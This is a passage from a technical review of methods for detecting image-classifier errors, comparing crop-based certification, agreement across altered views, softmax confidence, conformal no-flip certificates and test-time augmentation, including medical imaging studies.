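A good detector would keep the first factor low by returning no box. But Janouskova and colleagues found that Grounding DINO works well when the named object is known to be present and tends to return false matches when it may be absent. In STCert, the object is most likely to be absent when the original prediction is wrong, which is when the check has to work. They switched to OWLv2, which gave fewer false matches but missed more real objects.

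When the detector nearly always finds something, the check depends on the second factor, how often the classifier repeats its mistake. Using a different network to classify the crop may reduce these repeats, and Lee and Vijayan report that pairs of different networks detected errors more reliably.

Requiring only one region to match makes false certificates more likely. Suppose a correct label has an 80% chance of matching on any one region and a wrong label has a 20% chance. With one region, a correct label is four times as likely to pass as a wrong one. With three independent regions, a correct label passes 99% of the time and a wrong one 49%, so the ratio falls to about two. Regions from the same picture are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, but in the same direction. The rule is still reasonable for a photograph of a flock in which one bird is clear and the others are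 partly hidden.

### Other ways to choose where to look

STCert searches only for the predicted class, while the older *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) also considers other probable classes. It takes the three or five most probable classes and, for each one, finds the part of the image that contributed most to its score. A second network, trained on such patches from correctly classified images, scores how well each patch fits its class. The method then combines these scores with the original ones. On a dataset of 200 bird species, this raised a ResNet-101's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% with three candidate classes and 85.4% with five.

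Guided Zoom changes answers instead of rejecting them, so these figures do not show how well it detects errors. Its design does address a weakness of STCert. If an image has convincing regions for both "paddle" and "canoe", testing only "paddle" appears to confirm that label, while testing both shows that the evidence is inconclusive.

Using the classifier's own guesses as prompts can lower accuracy. On Hard ImageNet, Janouskova and colleagues prompted a detector with each of the most probable classes and kept only each crop's score for the class used in the prompt. Choosing the class with the highest score gave an accuracy of 95.6%, compared with 97.3% for full images and 97.8% for crops found with the true label. Averaging the crop scores with the full-image scores gave 97.7%, slightly more than full images alone.

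Janouskova and colleagues' 2025 method searches for objects without using class names. It finds anything that looks like an object, classifies each candidate and picks one by multiplying the classifier's confidence by a score for how object-like the region is. A wrong first answer therefore can't cause the search to miss the right object, but the crop may show an object other than the labelled one. On Hard ImageNet, where the labelled object is often small or off-centre, the accuracy of an unmodified network fell from 81.3% on full images to 76.4% on these crops, a drop that Janouskova and colleagues attribute to the search. If the answers for the crop and the full image disagree, it could be only because they concern different objects.

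Lee and Vijayan's follow-up, *Two out of Three (ToT)*, still prompts the detector, but always with the broad category, because the detector handles "dog" better than "retriever". Any predicted breed therefore leads to the same dog, so only the classifier's prediction on the crop can reveal a wrong breed. Each region gives three crops: the original box and two that extend it by five and ten pixels on every side. A match with any crop of any region counts as agreement.

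These changes made the check much more lenient. On ordinary images from Mixed_13 and Geirhos_16, it rejected only about 6% of predictions, and those it accepted were more accurate than the full set. The networks also had an easier task than in the STCert tests, because they could choose only from the classes in each subset.

A 6% refusal rate limits how much the check can improve accuracy among the accepted predictions. ResNet50 was right on 90.6% of Mixed_13 images, so even if every refused prediction had been wrong, wrong answers on about 3.4% of all images would still have passed the check. Accuracy among the accepted predictions could therefore have reached at most about 96%. Blurring the crops made the accepted predictions more accurate but also increased the number of refusals.

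When the first two predictions disagree, ToT uses a third, based on the network's internal activity. The method sorts the activity patterns of training images into 1,000 clusters and counts how often each cluster occurs with each class. For a new image, these counts give the two most likely classes. ToT answers with the more likely class if it matches either earlier prediction, answers with the second class if only that one matches, and gives no answer if neither does. Unlike STCert, ToT can therefore replace a wrong answer.

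### The missing comparison at equal coverage

Neither STCert nor ToT has been compared with the simplest alternative, which is to reject the same number of images by their MSP. Lee and Vijayan compare certified predictions with all original predictions, and the ToT evaluation does the same. Almost any sensible confidence score would look good in that comparison. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, used the MSP as its confidence score partly because the MSP performs solidly against other methods.

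Suppose a network is right on 80% of images, and its MSP has an AUROC of 0.86, about what Bahat and Shakhnarovich measured for a ResNeXt on ImageNet. Suppose also that the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width. By a rough calculation, if a user accepts the 75% of predictions with the highest MSP, about 91% of them will be correct. An AUROC of 0.80 would give 89%, and one of 0.90 would give 93%.

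The corresponding figure for STCert with blank backgrounds on Mixed_10 was about 92%, at a similar coverage. On these assumptions, the two methods are too close to tell which is better. The box version certified more correct predictions and may do better, but a proper comparison would require the MSP of the same networks on the same images.

Such a test would be easy to run with the accuracy-coverage curve (the risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of risk) described in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). The MSP gives a full curve, while STCert gives one point for the blanked version, one for the plain box and one for each context width. If those points lie above the MSP curve, the crop is a better check than the MSP at the same coverage. If they lie on or below it, the crop could still help when combined with the MSP, but testing that would require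 comparing images with equal MSP.

Errors within categories and errors across them need separate curves. When a network confuses two similar breeds, it may divide its probability between them, which lowers the MSP. An MSP threshold might therefore remove mainly errors within categories, while STCert is better at removing errors across them. The methods would then complement each other, and STCert could be worth the extra computation where mistaking a dog for a lion matters more than mistaking its breed. Lee and Vijayan's results are not enough to confirm this because they do not show how confident the networks were in each kind of error.

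Newer work on confidence has not tested a crop of the predicted object either. Kalita and Singh compared stability with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) across 201 evaluations but did not include such a crop.

The closest test comes from a different task, answering questions about images. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) studied models that can zoom in on an image before they answer, and used the resulting crops as evidence. A small second model learns to estimate whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image, and whether they support the answer. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these three estimates.

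The table compares this score with two others for the same answers from one model, Pixel-Reasoner. One is the model's own log-probability for its answer. The other comes from a second model trained only to predict whether an answer is correct. The numbers are AURC values multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Benchmark | Log-probability | Trained on correctness only | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|
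| V* Bench | 15.7 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| HR-Bench-8k | 22.6 | 17.4 | 18.1 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 43.5 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| VizWiz | 51.3 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| AdVQA | 40.3 | 33.0 | 32.2 |

SIEVES beat the log-probability on all five benchmarks, but most of the improvement came from training a second model on correctness alone. Scoring the crops as well lowered the AURC by another 0.8 to 1.9 points on four benchmarks and raised it by 0.7 on the fifth. The crops mattered more under a strict error limit. With a 5% limit on V* Bench, users could accept 9.7% of answers with SIEVES, 1.4% with the model trained only on correctness and 0.1% with the log-probability.

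These results support the general idea that a well-chosen crop can reveal errors that confidence scores miss, but they are weaker support for STCert's rule. In SIEVES, the answering model chooses its crops before it gives its answer, and the second model is trained on labelled examples to recognise good evidence. STCert chooses the crop to fit an answer the classifier has already given, and checks only whether the same classifier repeats it.

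## The case that agreement mostly repeats the model's confidence

Kalita and Singh compared agreement under small alterations of the whole image with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the same networks. Across 201 evaluations, the MSP was on average better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones in every type of network they tried. They explain mathematically that whether a small change flips a label depends mostly on the margin, which is already known from running the network on the original image.

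### Six mild changes and a combined score

Kalita and Singh make six copies of each image:

- rotated by two degrees
- 10% brighter
- with 10% more contrast
- with faint random noise (a standard deviation of 1% of the pixel range)
- slightly blurred
- saved as a JPEG at quality 75

To check that these changes leave the label valid, they gave a vision-language model 360 altered and 60 unaltered images without their labels. It assigned the original class to all 420.

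The size of a change to an image's pixels is a poor guide to its effect on a network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, brightening changed the pixels about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but it flipped only 2.8% of predictions, compared with 21.7% for JPEG.

From the six copies, Kalita and Singh calculate the label stability S and the confidence deviation D, which is the average change in the top probability. They combine the two into a *consistency score*:

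C = ½ S + ½ (1 − D)

Suppose five of the six copies keep the original label, so S is 0.83, and the top probability changes by 0.06 on average, which is D. The combined score C is then 0.89. A prediction that never changes its label, but whose top probability changes by 0.23, gets almost the same score. C alone therefore doesn't show which kind of instability occurred.

### How far the logits must move

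Suppose an image has logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.2 for dog and 0.5 for fox. The margin between the top two classes is 1.8. A blurred copy will have slightly different logits. The list of changes, one per class, is the *logit displacement* Δ, and its length ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The dog logit has to gain 1.8 on the cat logit to equal it. The shortest displacement that does this lowers the cat logit by 0.9 and raises the dog logit by 0.9, so both end at 3.1. Its length is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.27, compared with 1.8 for raising the dog logit alone. So when the margin is 1.8, no displacement shorter than about 1.27 can flip the label.

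The general rule follows in three steps. Let γ be the margin, a the size of the change in the winning logit, and b the size of the change in the logit that overtakes it. If the label flips, then

γ ≤ a + b ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

The first step holds because the gap between two logits cannot close by more than the sum of their changes. The second holds because 2(a² + b²) exceeds (a + b)² by (a − b)², which is never negative. The third holds because changes in the other classes can only make Δ longer.

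This inequality holds for any network, image or view. However, a long displacement does not always change the label. For example, adding 2 to all three logits gives a displacement of length about 3.5 but changes neither the label nor the probabilities.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) had already used a similar rule in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to protect networks against attackers. A network's *Lipschitz constant* L limits how fast its output can change. If the pixels move by a distance ε, the logits move by at most Lε, so a margin above √2 · Lε rules out a flip. This gives a minimum size for any change that could fool the network. Kalita and Singh measure the logits' displacement directly, so they do not need the constant.

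### When agreement can add information

The original logits and the displacements together determine both label stability and confidence deviation. Since the user already has the original logits, any new information must come from the displacements. Kalita and Singh turn this into a *redundancy condition*. Suppose that, among images with the same original logits z, the displacements follow the same distribution for correct and wrong predictions. Then

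P(correct | z, S, D) = P(correct | z)

and the two stability measures add nothing.

Imagine many photographs for which the network produces the cat logits above. Most are of cats, but some are of dogs misclassified as cats. If blurring moves the logits of both groups in the same way, a flip is equally likely for a right answer and a wrong one. If blurring tends to remove whatever made the dogs look like cats, their logits will move further towards "dog" than those of the real cats, and a flip will be a sign of error. The argument for stability depends on this second case being common.

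The theorem compares stability with the best possible score that uses the original logits, and that score may be better than the MSP. A score that uses several views could therefore beat the MSP even where the condition holds, as averaged confidence did on CIFAR-10. If the condition fails, a crude count of unchanged labels might still leave out most of the new information.

### Results on clean images

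The main tests use *clean* images, meaning test images without added noise or other damage. They come from CIFAR-10, STL-10, Intel-Scene (photographs of six kinds of scene) and OCTMNIST (small retinal scans). Kalita and Singh ran every combination of network and dataset three times with different random choices, scoring 1,000 images in each run.

In the table below, a "frozen" network keeps the features it learned on ImageNet, and only its final layer learns the new classes. The mixed collection contains 13 frozen networks of various designs, tested on CIFAR-10. Each ensemble has five final layers that share one frozen network. The numbers are AUROCs.

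| Networks | Runs | MSP | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed collection | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

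For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score trailed the MSP by 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073. It was worse for all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The gap was smallest for the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, but the consistency score beat the MSP in only 3 of 42 runs there.

Label stability does badly partly because it is coarse. With six copies it can take only seven values, and most predictions get the highest one. On STL-10, the frozen convolutional networks kept their label on more than 97% of copies. Many correct predictions therefore tie with wrong ones, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

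The consistency score breaks many of these ties with the confidence deviation, which itself depends on the MSP, so a high score can just reflect a high MSP. Softmax probabilities change little when they are already close to 1. With two classes, reducing the difference between the two logits by 0.5 lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.845, but lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.984. The deviation is more than eight times as large for the less confident prediction.

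To improve the score, Kalita and Singh tested three other definitions of confidence deviation, including one based on the whole probability vector. The best raised the frozen convolutional networks' result from 0.819 to 0.833, still well below the MSP. Changing the weights of the score's two parts made almost no difference.

The changes do not seem to have been too mild to expose mistakes, because stronger versions of all six made the score worse. On the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC fell from 0.903 at the weakest of five settings to 0.755 at the strongest, while the MSP's was 0.920.

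Consistency is also a poor way to judge a whole network. Kalita and Singh trained one final layer for only 50 steps. It was right on 79.3% of images but spread its probabilities so evenly that its average confidence was 25.5%. Its mean consistency score was 0.945. A fully trained version was 92.1% accurate but scored almost the same, at 0.955. The barely trained layer's confidence was so low everywhere that small changes hardly moved it.

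The consistency score also takes seven runs of the network per image instead of one, and in practice computing it took about 8 to 15 times as long.

### The comparison at equal confidence

A score could rank predictions less accurately than the MSP and still help when combined with it. To test this, Kalita and Singh took the 84 runs with frozen convolutional networks and transformers and sorted the images in each run into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they checked whether correct predictions had shorter displacements than wrong ones.

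AUROC averaged 0.515 and exceeded 0.5, the chance level, in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability did slightly better, at 0.535. When Kalita and Singh added both measures to a logistic regression that already used the margin, its AUROC rose by 0.003 on average. Labels flip mainly on images with small margins, which a ranking by margin already places near the bottom.

This is good evidence for redundancy, but one gap in the test is that it measures how far the logits move and not in which direction. A shift towards the runner-up class can flip the label when an equally large shift in another direction cannot. Label stability does depend on direction, so its score of 0.535 suggests that Kalita and Singh missed little by ignoring direction.

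The test also often leaves out confident mistakes, because it skips any group with fewer than five correct or five wrong predictions. A network that is 95% accurate makes about 50 errors on 1,000 images, mostly with small margins, so the groups with large margins will often have too few errors to be included. A second view would be most useful for catching the errors in those groups.

A separate analysis covers predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90. There were about 600 of these per run, including 15 errors. Even among these confident predictions, the margin had a higher AUROC (0.773) than the two stability measures, the consistency score (0.692) and label stability (0.508).

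The flip inequality helps explain the result for label stability. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.90, the runner-up has at most 0.10, so the margin is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. No displacement shorter than 1.55 can flip such a prediction, so most mild changes to the image will leave the label the same whether it is right or wrong. If label stability is treated as a yes-or-no check, its AUROC of 0.508 means that the pass rate for correct predictions is less than two percentage points higher than for wrong ones.

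The correlations support the same conclusion. Label stability and the margin had an average rank correlation of 0.55, but this fell to 0.07 once Kalita and Singh controlled for the model's confidence, measured by the MSP.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich's trained detector gained more from alternative views than Kalita and Singh's regressions did, but the results do not necessarily conflict. The detector received several logits for every copy of the image, while the regressions received only summaries such as label stability. The views may contain useful information that a count of unchanged labels discards.

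### Predicting stability from the margin

If the margin largely decides whether a label will flip, it should be possible to predict stability without making any copies of a new image. Kalita and Singh do this with a *no-flip certificate*, which uses a statistical method called split conformal prediction:

1. Collect a set of calibration images, which need no labels. Make the six copies of each one and multiply its longest logit displacement by √2. The result, R, is a margin large enough to rule out a flip on any of the six copies.
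2. Sort the values of R and choose a high one as the threshold. With 1,000 calibration images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, it is the 951st smallest.
3. Run the network once on each new image, and certify the prediction if its margin exceeds the threshold.

The certificate fails if it covers a prediction that one of the changes would flip. The flip inequality implies that this can happen only if the new image's R is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 1,001 values. Only 50 of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a failure is at most 50 in 1,001, just under 5%.

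The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the new image with any calibration image would not change the joint probability of the images. Random samples from one collection are exchangeable, but photographs from a new camera or a different hospital may not be exchangeable with the calibration images, and the threshold could then be too low.

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in the same 84 runs:

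| Permitted failure rate | Images certified | Certified but flipped | Accuracy if certified | Accuracy if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The failure rate stayed below the limit in every run, but the limit applies to all images, not just certified ones. At the 5% level, 23.2% of images were certified, so the guarantee alone would allow more than a fifth of the certified predictions to flip, although about one in a thousand did.

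At the 5% level, the certificate covered 63.5% of STL-10 images for the transformers but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks. Those networks kept their label on about 91% of CIFAR-10 copies, so the certificate leaves out many stable predictions. It is conservative because it uses the worst of six copies and assumes that the logits move in the worst direction.

For each image, Kalita and Singh also calculated an upper limit on the chance that a particular change would flip the model's prediction. These limits averaged 0.235, four to five times the flip rate they observed.

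The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network gives every husky a very high logit for "wolf", the certificate will cover those mistakes too. Many wrong predictions on the retinal scans were stable in this way. Certified predictions are highly accurate because the certificate is a threshold on the margin, and predictions with large margins are usually right.

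### Other attempts to beat a single pass

Several larger comparisons have also found simple confidence scores hard to outperform, though most did not test agreement between views. Kalita and Singh cite Jaeger and colleagues' *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023) as evidence that more elaborate methods rarely do better.

They also cite *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers that included Monte Carlo dropout, a method resembling a stability check. It runs a network repeatedly on the same image, switching off a random set of units each time, and treats uncertainty in the combined output as a warning. With 30 runs per image, it was consistently worse at ranking errors than the MSP from one ordinary run. It did well at a different task, recognising objects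 from classes the network had not learned.

The same study found that *temperature scaling*, which takes little computation, can strengthen the MSP. It divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on labelled images, before the softmax. Kalita and Singh describe it as leaving the MSP's ranking unchanged, and it made almost no difference on their networks. With more than two classes, however, this ranking can change.

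Dividing the logits by a constant can change how the MSP ranks images. Suppose one image has logits of 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and another has 3, 2 and −7. Their MSPs are 0.69 and 0.73, but dividing the logits by 0.5 raises these to 0.91 and 0.88, so the first image now ranks higher. Across the ImageNet classifiers, scaling usually improved the AUROC, mainly where the chosen constant was below 1. A fair test of a second view should therefore compare it with a tuned MSP as well as the raw one.

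The choice of network also matters. The best vision transformer in the study had an AUROC of 0.885 and could classify 47% of ImageNet images with 99% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 99% accuracy no matter how few images it classified. Someone who needs reliable confidence scores may gain more from changing the network than from adding views.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) compared confidence scores on ImageNet photographs altered with artificial noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage. Across the four kinds of alteration, the MSP's AUROC was between 0.849 and 0.863, and the highest logit's was between 0.800 and 0.817. DOCTOR, another score that uses only the softmax probabilities, was within about 0.001 of the MSP each time.

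Adding a weaker signal to the MSP can make it less useful. Gogulapati combined the MSP with a measure of distance between the network's internal features, and the combination was worse at ranking errors than the MSP alone. Adding entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, made almost no difference because it ranked the images in nearly the same order as the MSP.

Medical images are a useful test of more elaborate checks because errors are serious and hospitals use different equipment. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt et al. tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that none of the advanced methods consistently beat a simple softmax baseline. A 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues covered medical images whose source or quality had changed. According to Kalita and Singh's summary, no single score was best in every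 setting. This is weaker support for the MSP, because other scores may still do better in particular settings.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) compared agreement between views with confidence. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on images from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. The networks classified each of up to 12 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, separately as present or absent. The margin in this study is the distance between a finding's logit and the threshold for reporting it.

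Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. The margin was the best single score for detecting these false alarms in five of the six combinations of network and site. In the sixth, the convolutional network at Stanford, agreement between views did slightly better than the margin (0.616 against 0.607).

These results extend Kalita and Singh's ranking to full-sized medical images and a real change of hospital. They also show that the top-ranked score can be weak, since the margin's AUROC was between 0.646 and 0.685 in the five combinations where it came first. In Hanoi, discarding the half of the convolutional network's reports with the smallest margins reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%.

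*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) also studies chest X-rays but reaches a more favourable conclusion about stability. It makes small, clinically plausible changes to an image and measures how far the network's internal representation moves, whether or not the label changes. The paper reports that this exposes confident but unstable predictions that ordinary confidence scores miss.

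Both findings could be true, because a stability score may catch some confident errors even if it ranks predictions worse overall. Kalita and Singh found that a similar measure of internal movement did not beat the MSP on clean CIFAR-10 images. Whether the stability score adds anything on X-rays depends on how well it detects errors among images with equal confidence.

### How far the result extends to crops

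Kalita and Singh's evidence comes mostly from small images, 32 pixels wide in CIFAR-10 and 96 in STL-10. They used the networks trained on ImageNet only as frozen feature extractors for these datasets. None of the six changes isolates an object or adds surroundings to it.

The flip inequality still applies when the same network classifies a crop. But a crop can change the logits far more than a slight blur does, so the margin will rule out fewer flips. Correct and wrong predictions may also respond differently to cropping, because Lee and Vijayan's method searches the image for the predicted class, and a wrong label can lead it to a different region than the right one would. Two images with identical logits could therefore give very different results.

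The method also uses information from outside the classifier. Whether Grounding DINO finds a canoe in the picture does not depend on the classifier's logits for either view, so the redundancy theorem does not cover this check. Kalita and Singh's comparison within margin groups would still work for it.

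## Whether to count agreements or average the predictions

After running a network on several copies of an image, a user can count how many copies keep the original class or average the probabilities. Suppose a network that chooses between cat and dog gives two images the same probability of cat, 0.80. Four altered copies of each image then give these probabilities of cat:

| | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copies still "cat" | Average of all five |
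|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 0.73 |
| Second image | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 3 of 4 | 0.49 |

Both images have the same MSP and label stability, but their averages differ widely. Counting treats narrow agreement (0.52) the same as clear agreement (0.82), and narrow disagreement (0.45) the same as strong disagreement (0.05).

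With n copies, the average can be split into two parts:

average = original probability − n/(n + 1) × mean fall across the copies

For the second image, the probability of cat falls by 0.3875 on average, so the averaged score is 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.3875 = 0.49. The averaged score is therefore the MSP minus a penalty for instability. Label stability includes a coarse version of this penalty but not the MSP.

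Averaging also discards information. Five outputs of 0.73 would have the same average as the first image's outputs, even though none of those five copies would change the label.

The choice also matters when the views are used to choose the class. For the second image, cat wins the vote four to one, but the average slightly favours dog. *StableTTA* (2026) points out that averaging the logits can give a different result from averaging the probabilities. For example, if three copies have cat probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.01, the average is just over 0.50, so cat wins. But the gaps between the cat and dog logits are about 1.1, 1.1 and −4.6, which average to −0.8, so dog wins. Averaging logits can let one very confident copy outweigh the others.

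### Votes and averages from the same views

Kalita and Singh compared the two approaches on the 13 networks in which only the final layer was trained on CIFAR-10. The average confidence across mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.742 for the share of copies whose predicted label was unchanged. Both scores used the same kind of copies, so most of the gap probably comes from how they summarise the predictions. But the average only tied with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so running the network on extra copies brought no improvement.

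Averaging beat the MSP on the 14 networks trained end to end on CIFAR-10 (0.939 against 0.920). Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that no score in this family would beat the MSP on clean images, and they report this result as the exception. Their explanation is that averaging can improve the network's estimate of the class probabilities, while agreement is only a second, noisier measurement of the same thing.

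That may be right, but the experiments do not settle it. The test of whether right and wrong predictions move differently at equal margin covered only networks with frozen features. The gain from averaging appeared on the other networks, where the views might carry new information about errors.

Overconfidence is another possible reason for the difference. On CIFAR-10, the frozen convolutional networks' confidence closely matched their accuracy, but a final layer retrained on the features of one end-to-end network had a mean confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 92.1%. When a network gives many predictions a score close to 1, averaging over views may spread those scores out and make them easier to rank.

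Averaging also tends to beat voting in studies of accuracy. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pretrained networks on microscope images of tissue. Tissue has no natural way up, so they used all eight combinations of quarter turns and mirror flips. Averaging logits and averaging probabilities raised accuracy by the same amount, while majority voting raised it about 30% less. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025), averaging also consistently beat voting for small models that produce text from images.

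### Reconciling the positive and negative results

Much of the disagreement between the papers disappears once one separates scores that measure only change from scores that average confidence.

In Bahat and Shakhnarovich's 2018 experiments, divergence alone at best matched the MSP. Their 2020 method averages the probability of the original class, and it improved on the MSP on every dataset. Kalita and Singh also beat the MSP with an average, while their negative results were for scores that measure change.

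One of those scores, which is close to the penalty in the formula above, combines label stability with the change in the original class's probability, but not the original probability itself. For the frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.876 for the MSP. The penalty alone therefore ranks predictions worse than the MSP does, even though subtracting a penalty from the MSP can improve the ranking.

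The 2020 results are better evidence for averaged confidence than for agreement. Neither they nor the results for the trained detector from 2018 show how much of the gain came from detecting unstable predictions and how much from reducing random error in the network's scores.

House-number digits are a special case because the MSP ranked predictions on them so badly that most of the useful information must have come from the copies.

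### When averaging makes a correct answer wrong

So far, the average has served as a confidence score for the original prediction. In most uses of TTA, the average replaces that prediction, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

In *When and Why Test-Time Augmentation Works*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) counted *corrections* (wrong answers made right) and *corruptions* (right answers made wrong) separately, instead of reporting only the net effect of these changes. They tested four networks on ImageNet and on Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Their standard set had 30 views of each image, made from two flips, five crops and three scales.

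Averaging nearly always raised accuracy, but for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels it changed were wrong afterwards. Crops caused many of the changes from correct to incorrect labels because they favour small or off-centre parts of an image. For example, one picture's label changed from "palace" to "dome". Among the flower images, averaging hurt accuracy most for bougainvilleas, probably because some crops cut off the white stamens that distinguish them. It helped most for roses because their petals look much the same in any crop.

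Networks gained less if they were more accurate or if their predictions already changed little across the views. Adding 60% to 70% more training images of flowers nearly eliminated the gain.

Shanmugam and colleagues then replaced the plain average with a weighted one, learning the weights from labelled images. One version, AugTTA, has one weight per view, while the other, ClassTTA, has a weight for each combination of view and class and so needs more labelled examples. They used a small validation set to choose between the two, selecting ClassTTA for the flowers and AugTTA for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With the standard views, the resulting method beat the original network in all eight combinations of network and dataset. On the flowers, it learned to ignore copies enlarged by 10%, which had changed the networks' predictions most often.

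In the newer tissue study, Chen and colleagues found 1.6 corrections for every corruption across all networks and datasets. On TCGA-UT, the hardest dataset, which has 31 classes, the ratio fell from about 2 for the weakest networks to about 1.3 for the strongest. Accuracy there rose by an average of 1.98 percentage points for general-purpose networks and 0.50 for networks pretrained on tissue. Neither the margin nor the entropy of the original output reliably predicted which changes would be corrections (AUROC about 0.56).

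A user can avoid corruptions by keeping the original label and treating it as suspect when the averaged prediction gives a different one. For the tissue-trained networks on TCGA-UT, the two labels differed on 4.4% of images. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the original label was right for about a quarter of these images, compared with about 74% overall. Disagreement is therefore a strong warning, but it would catch only about one error in eight.

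Chen and colleagues included a network designed to give the same answer for all eight views. Its answers on TCGA-UT agreed almost perfectly across views, but its accuracy was 69.6%. Neither counting agreements nor averaging predictions over these views can help with such a network.

Chen and colleagues saved computation by using all eight views only when the original output had high entropy. For the tissue-trained networks on TCGA-UT, 21% of images met this condition, and limiting the extra views to those images kept about 85% of the gain in accuracy. This shortcut would work less well for error detection, because confident mistakes would never get the extra views.

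### A medical test in which accuracy collapsed

Averaging can do much more damage than these studies suggest. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested it on three sets of medical images only 28 pixels wide: PathMNIST (bowel tissue), DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). The four models were a logistic regression, a simple neural network, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. Each prediction was an average over 50 copies of the image, not including the original, with random flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast.

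Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On PathMNIST, the ResNet-18 fell from 87.0% to 55.4% and the small convolutional network from 88.1% to 59.6%. On BloodMNIST, they fell by 10.0 and 14.8 points, respectively. Only the ResNet-18 on skin lesions improved, by 1.6 points.

Voting, averaging and weighting by confidence all gave similar results. If a network misclassifies most of the copies, combining its predictions differently cannot help much. Some losses were even larger, up to 43 points, when a single altered copy replaced the original, and adding more copies recovered only part of them.

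Medeiros mainly blames *batch normalization*, a step in many convolutional networks that rescales internal signals using averages stored during training. These networks had trained on unaltered images, so the stored averages did not suit the altered ones. In a follow-up test that added the original image to the altered copies, for ten views in total, the ResNet-18 lost 7.2 points on BloodMNIST. Recalculating the averages from altered images cut that loss to 1.3 points but worsened results on PathMNIST. The logistic regression, which has no batch normalization, also lost 5.3 points on PathMNIST and 7.7 on BloodMNIST, so the broader problem seems to be unfamiliar inputs.

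The tissue study supports this. Chen and colleagues used the bowel-tissue dataset that PathMNIST reproduces at lower resolution. Their ResNet-18 started at 86.9% accuracy, almost the same as the ResNet-18 in the PathMNIST study, but averaging raised its accuracy by 1.1 points, whereas it lowered the other model's by 31.6. Their model had trained on ImageNet and received larger images, and its copies were made with quarter turns and flips, which rearrange pixels without blurring them or cutting any off. The comparison is therefore uncontrolled, but it suggests that the copies and the training caused the harm, not averaging itself.

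Keeping the original image in the average also helped. With one altered copy, including the original reduced the small network's loss on PathMNIST from 37.0 points to 8.6. The benefit shrank with ten or more copies, because the original was then only a small part of the average.

Averaging can lower accuracy and still give a useful confidence score. On the house-number digits, the averaged labels were less accurate than those from the original image alone, but the average ranked the original predictions much better. Medeiros did not measure how well the averages ranked errors.

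### A medical test in which calibration improved

In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make the output probabilities of commercial AI systems match the true rates of disease. Hospitals often buy systems that reveal only these probabilities. The researchers simulated such systems with two networks of their own, one to detect pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) and the other to detect bleeding inside the skull, both in three-dimensional CT scans.

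They altered each scan in six ways, including rotation, motion blur and noise, at three strengths each. A radiologist reviewed the settings to keep the results realistic. Their method, DualTTA, combines the 18 outputs in two steps:

1. It takes a weighted average of the outputs for the altered scans, with one weight per alteration, as in AugTTA.
2. It blends this average with the output for the original scan. If the blend would change the predicted class, the method reduces the average's share until the class stays the same. It makes an exception when the average is more confident than the original output by over 0.10.

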